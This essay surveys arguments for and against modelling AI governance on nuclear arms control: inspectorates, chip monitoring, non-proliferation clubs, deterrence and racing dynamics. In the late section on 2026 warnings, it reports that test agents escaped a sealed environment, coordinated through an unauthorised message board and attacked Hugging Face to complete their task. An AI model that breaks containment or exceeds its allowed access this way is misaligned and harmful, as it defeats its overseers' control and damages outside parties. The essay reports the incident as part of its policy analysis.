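In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating artificial intelligence (AI), as Röhrlich recounts. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has also proposed a body like the IAEA. Also in May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

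Researchers were already comparing AI to nuclear weapons by 2015, when Grace's study of Szilard appeared. By 2025, Hatz had found 43 works in English that use nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI. The comparison appeals to researchers partly because of the scale of the possible harm. The nuclear order also has a reputation as one of the few successes of global governance, since dozens of states could have built the bomb and only ten did.

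### What writers on AI borrow

Hatz groups the works by the problem they address. Some look back to the 1940s, when scientists first tried to control a technology whose effects nobody could predict. Others cover deterrence and arms races, the treaties and the IAEA, or the safety rules for nuclear power stations. The safety rules concern accidents rather than the spread of weapons, and a government can adopt them without waiting for other countries. One proposal would require AI developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below a fixed level, as nuclear operators must. Writers have also looked at nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps what it must pay and requires it to have insurance.

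Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Strategists can use the concept of deterrence to describe how rivalry over AI works, and a failed nuclear measure can serve as a warning. The bold proposals of the 1940s also make equally bold proposals for AI easier to discuss, but they show little about whether such proposals are feasible, because the Baruch Plan was negotiated and then failed. Hatz included only works that draw recommendations from a nuclear case, so her review shows how people use the comparison but not how many experts reject it.

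### An inspectorate for AI

An AI version of the IAEA would set safety standards, do technical research, and check that governments and companies kept to the rules. Its inspectors would find it easier to monitor the chips used to make advanced AI models than the models themselves. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and they have to buy and house all those chips. The finished model would be hard to monitor because it is a file of numbers, known as weights, that fits on ordinary disks.

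Nuclear inspectors compare a state's records of its material with what they measure. An AI inspectorate could do the same with chips, and would avoid some of the measurement errors that occur at reprocessing plants because chips can be counted individually. Hidden chips would be harder to find than hidden nuclear material, though, because they give off no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues point out in a study that Hatz summarises.

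Misuse of chips would also be harder to detect. Plutonium that a state diverts to a bomb goes missing from the accounts, but a chip used for a forbidden training run stays in its rack. Inspectors would therefore have to know how the chips had been used as well as where they were.

An agreement to limit AI chips would need an equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for a first bomb. Waiting does not help a country that has half that much, but a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. Ten thousand chips running for ten months do about as much computing as 100,000 chips running for one month. The limit would also have to fall as programmers found more efficient methods. If they halved the computing needed each year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to 12,500 within three years to prevent the same model from being trained.

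Baker's study of nuclear arms control is one of the more hopeful in Hatz's review. He argues that checking AI agreements might become no harder than checking nuclear ones, provided inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. The nuclear precedent supports starting early. The IAEA needed fourteen years from its founding to agree on rules covering a country's entire nuclear industry, and AI has been advancing much faster than that.

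Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also mention the IAEA's weaknesses. The agency can report that a state has broken the rules but cannot make it stop. Many of these writers therefore expect AI to end up with several overlapping bodies, each with different features taken from nuclear inspection, civil aviation or climate science.

### Chips in place of fissile material

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz also reviews, takes its name and some of its logic from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating states would commit to regulating the domestic development of the most capable AI systems, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and together restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Membership would bring access to the technology, which would give governments a reason to join.

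Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar arrangement based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which only states with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that the news site Minval published in Russian, describes his plan as a kind of non-proliferation regime for AI.

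During Atoms for Peace in the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for customers, which made it hard for either to set strict terms. A chip club would have the same trouble if China, or another outsider, began selling comparable chips without conditions. Under Atoms for Peace, a supplier could also sell a power reactor while holding back enrichment and reprocessing, but chip sellers have less to hold back, since the chips that run a hospital's software may also be able to train a dangerous model. They could instead keep the chips at home and rent out computing time, much as the planners of 1946 wanted to lease reactor fuel.

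The club would also divide the world into members and outsiders. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as the same problem the NPT had, and propose an "NPT+" that would allow a limited number of states to have advanced AI in exchange for rules on its use and a mechanism for sharing the benefits with everyone else. India rejected the original treaty in 1968 partly because its promised benefits were vague, so an NPT+ would probably have to spell out the sharing in much more detail.

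### Joint development and mutual vulnerability

Governments could instead build advanced AI together. Some writers take as their model CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members jointly pay for machines that none of them would want to buy alone. Scientists from every member country use the results. A CERN for AI could pool chips and researchers in the same way. But CERN does not forbid anyone to do physics elsewhere, and a joint AI laboratory would prevent a race only if its members also agreed not to build rival systems at home.

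Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the stronger idea behind the Baruch Plan, an international body with a monopoly on the dangerous work. They admit that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that no modern precedent exists. The proposal would also face the same obstacle as in 1946, because the leading country would have to give up its lead and the others would have to trust it to do so.

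According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping further spread. They therefore think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and what they would gain from restraint.

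The order of events fits, since only the United States had the bomb in 1946 and both superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons by 1968. But two agreements are very few to generalise from. Each superpower could also already do terrible damage to the other while their quarrel over a NATO nuclear fleet held up the treaty, so mutual vulnerability may have been necessary for agreement but was not enough to produce it.

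The NPT also restricted other countries without limiting the superpowers' own arsenals. The closest AI equivalent would therefore be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous systems away from third parties. An agreement to slow AI development in both countries would be more like the later missile treaties, which were harder to reach.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual vulnerability to AI and call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that tried to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would have to expect its rivals to attack the data centres it depended on, which might deter it from trying. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas this version depends on discovering a project and disabling it before it succeeds. That is closer to Israel's 1981 attack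 on the Iraqi reactor, which by Hymans's account backfired.

### How closely the two technologies match

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), also published by RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that international controls like the nuclear ones might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical things that governments can monitor. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) and *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argue that AI does not fit this description well enough. The table combines the main similarities and differences that these writers describe.

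| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only costly plants can make | The most advanced chips. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML | Both have a bottleneck, but better methods reduce the need for chips |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight, with errors at large plants | Yes, one by one, but the count does not show how owners use the chips | Inspectors would have to monitor use as well as stocks |
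| Copying the finished product | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the file can copy a model at almost no cost | One theft or public release can undo the controls |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly companies. In 2023 they built 51 notable models and governments built two | Governments have to control firms as well as watch each other |
| Civilian value | Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy | Uses in almost every industry | Restrictions cost far more |
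| A visible disaster | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None on that scale | Leaders have to act on a danger the public has not seen |
| Agreement on the danger | Wide agreement about what a bomb does | Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are | Governments may not agree on what to prevent |

The biggest difference is that AI models are easy to copy. Bomb designs leaked too, but they were of limited use without fissile material. A copied model needs no comparable material, although running it for many users still takes a lot of chips. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone who has the model can cheaply remove its safeguards through further training.

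Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls have historically worked much less well on software and data than on physical goods. Vermeer's example of encryption illustrates this. The American government failed to stop the spread of free encryption software, and the courts' protection of free speech made it doubtful that the government could legally do so. Vermeer therefore warns policymakers against relying on any control over the distribution of software or model weights.

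### Does AI have anything like uranium?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They think AI has no such thing. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American controls. Chinese companies may in time learn to make equivalents, and the controls give them a strong reason to do so. Programmers can also get more out of the chips they have. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments will not need big stocks of restricted chips. Export controls can then only delay competitors from catching up.

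Most of Horowitz and Kahn's argument is persuasive, but they make nuclear materials sound more naturally scarce than they were. They call plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals" and contrast AI with a technology that depends on concentrated raw materials. But uranium ore turned out to be common, and few countries had the plants to make fissile material from it. Similarly, few countries today have the plants to make advanced chips.

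Nuclear export controls also mostly delayed weapons programs, as in Pakistan's case, so smuggling and substitution are not enough to set AI apart. AI differs because the chip bottleneck could quickly lose its importance, whereas a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a nuclear weapon has a binary value, because a state either has one or doesn't, and even a crude bomb changes how others treat it. The value of an AI system, they argue, rises gradually with its performance. This slightly oversimplifies the nuclear case, since the possibility that a state might build a bomb can also affect how others treat it. West Germany gained a larger say in NATO's planning partly because nobody could be sure it would never build a bomb, and other states notice that Japan's plutonium stock gives it the option. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence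 could give its inventor a lasting advantage, although they consider the concept vague and unproven. Advocates of nuclear-style controls are usually worried about that case, so the disagreement is partly about how likely it is.

They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and they think pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from this work. These bodies suit the ordinary uses of AI well, but they are much less useful against a government that deliberately builds a dangerous system in secret, which is the problem the IAEA's inspectors deal with.

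### Where peaceful use ends

Klyman and Piliero make a different objection. They write that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The same AI model, however, might help a chemist design a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. Inspectors could not allow one use and ban the other, because they could not tell the two apart by looking at the equipment.

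Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies that the line between peaceful and military uses is not inherent in nuclear technology. Negotiators drew it over many years, and most proliferation crises have been disputes over where it lies. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Iran has insisted on its right to enrich uranium for reactors. Klyman and Piliero are also wrong to say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since Japan has spent decades building a plant to recover plutonium for reactor fuel.

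Röhrlich's point weakens the claim that AI cannot have a threshold because nature has not provided one. The IAEA's threshold of 20 per cent enrichment is a convention, and governments could adopt an equally artificial rule for AI, such as requiring a licence for any training run above a certain amount of computing. However, they would have to revise such a rule constantly. The nuclear negotiators at least knew from physics which materials to negotiate over, and the amount needed for a bomb did not change during the negotiations.

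Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what states do with AI where it is impossible to limit who has it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from having hackers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules for warships operating close to each other, including advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero think that states could give similar notice of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They accept that chips offer some control over who builds the most advanced models, but expect almost no control once a model has been released.

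They also want the United States and China to share safety technology, as Washington once shared ideas about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Ding, whose study Hatz reviews, finds that such sharing becomes harder as the technology becomes more complex. Rivals can pass each other simple information, but helping with a complicated safety system takes close cooperation, in which each side risks revealing its own secrets. AI safety methods are probably complicated enough to pose this problem.

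### How good the nuclear precedent is

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also questions whether the nuclear order worked well enough to copy. Like the country histories, it finds that American pressure, cost and domestic politics often did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than international institutions did, and that determined states built the bomb anyway. The essay overstates the effect of Israeli air strikes when it says they destroyed Iraq's programme, because Iraq's main secret effort came later.

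The essay also credits luck, along with treaties and hotlines, for the absence of nuclear war, and copying Cold War institutions would not reproduce that luck. In October 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

If most governments never much wanted the bomb, the analogy has a further weakness. In that case, the nuclear regime had to restrain only a few determined states, whereas nearly every government and large company wants better AI, for profits and better services as well as military power. Controls that worked when demand was weak could fail with AI. They would be more likely to work if they covered only systems that few people need, such as models unusually able to help make biological weapons, though developers cannot always separate that ability from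 ordinary skill in biology.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for War on the Rocks, finds the nuclear comparison more useful as criticism of the AI companies. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of the leading AI companies decide more or less alone whether to release systems that could eventually harm millions of people. Voters did not choose these executives and cannot remove them, whereas a president can be impeached and officers can refuse an illegal order. A released model causes harm less directly than a nuclear launch, since the harm depends on what other people do with the model.

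Gibbons also points out that nuclear states aim to keep their weapons safe, secure and under control at all times, which the Pentagon calls "surety", whereas AI companies make money by distributing their product as widely as possible. She credits the companies with some caution, because Anthropic first gave its Mythos 5 model only to trusted users, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced model. She argues that if the most powerful models are as dangerous as some of their makers claim, companies should guard them like warheads, but she doubts that this is possible.

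*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Some evidence of this has appeared in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the race "Manhattan Project 2". People who compare AI to the bomb may want inspections, but others may take the comparison as a reason to build advanced AI before China does.

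### The warnings of 2026 and the atomic scientists

Some of the people building AI see themselves in the atomic scientists. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Szilard, according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay. In June 2026 he published an essay calling on governments to stop the release of risky models. In September he called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning that it should slow down voluntarily so that regulators could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and that Anthropic would start with the evaluators on its own. Altman promised to do the same. Employees at AI companies have also resigned publicly and asked for regulation.

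An incident in July 2026 gave these warnings some weight. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in a sealed environment without internet access. Gibbons describes how the agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, escaped through a weakness in the system, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for their task.

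Amodei can decide what his own company trains and releases, a power Szilard never had. But he also sells the product he is warning about, and fellow physicists distrusted Szilard's motives over a single patent. A leading company gains from rules that slow its rivals, so outsiders have good reason to check whether the rules it proposes would bind it.

The closest parallel to a voluntary AI slowdown is Szilard's secrecy pact of 1939, which collapsed because of a single refusal in Paris. A slowdown would need the main American companies to agree, and then Chinese ones.

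In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth explains the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 points a year if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each side gains more by racing, whatever the other does. If the game repeats, a side that cheats gains 5 in the first year, then 1 a year once the other side starts racing too. After ten years it has 14 points, compared with 30 if both had kept the agreement. Kluth thinks the Cold War became stable through this kind of repetition.

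Repetition helps only if cheating can be punished in a later round. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins," and if he is right, the first to cheat might gain a lead that protects it from punishment. Kluth therefore prefers the game of chicken as a model, in which two drivers speed towards each other and either can crash through misjudgement. Stafford and colleagues, whose model of technology races Hatz reviews, also find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

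Kluth thinks that neither Washington nor Beijing sees a way to ease off, because one believes it is narrowly ahead and the other cannot slow down without losing. But Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 began while neither superpower was sure that it would lose by stopping, which suggests that uncertainty about who is ahead can be useful. However, each superpower could detect most of the other's tests, and no one can yet detect a rival's AI training run as reliably.

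The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that AI has not had its Hiroshima, an event that turns fear into political action, and that escapes like the one in July are too remote from people's lives to build lasting pressure. Röhrlich considers the usual account of Hiroshima too simple. It took more than a decade after the bombings to set up the IAEA, and mass protest came only with the fallout scare of the 1950s. If AI follows that pattern, a smaller harm that people experience in daily life might do more to bring about regulation than a distant disaster.

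The atomic scientists' warnings also had unintended effects. Gibbons notes that late in life Einstein called signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret. AI researchers who describe how powerful their systems may become also risk unintended effects, as the calls for a new Manhattan Project suggest.

Vermeer's history of genetic engineering includes a more encouraging example for scientists. In the 1970s molecular biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause held until they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California, and research then resumed. The researchers were few, they agreed on the risks, and they discussed narrow technical questions. Later calls for a moratorium on editing the genes of human embryos had none of these advantages, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have made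 the first gene-edited babies. A pause in AI would look more like the later case, because billions of dollars are at stake and there is no consensus on the danger.

Specialists in nuclear weapons have begun to work on AI. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the atomic scientists' movement, held a discussion on what the nuclear age can teach about AI. FAS (2026) reports that the experts saw plenty of room for policy to reduce the risks of using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes another initiative, whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before choices made now become hard to undo.

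In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. The nuclear record partly supports this. In Miller's view, the American laws of the late 1970s made threats of sanctions believable, but the secrecy in the 1946 act had made the American offer of international control less believable.
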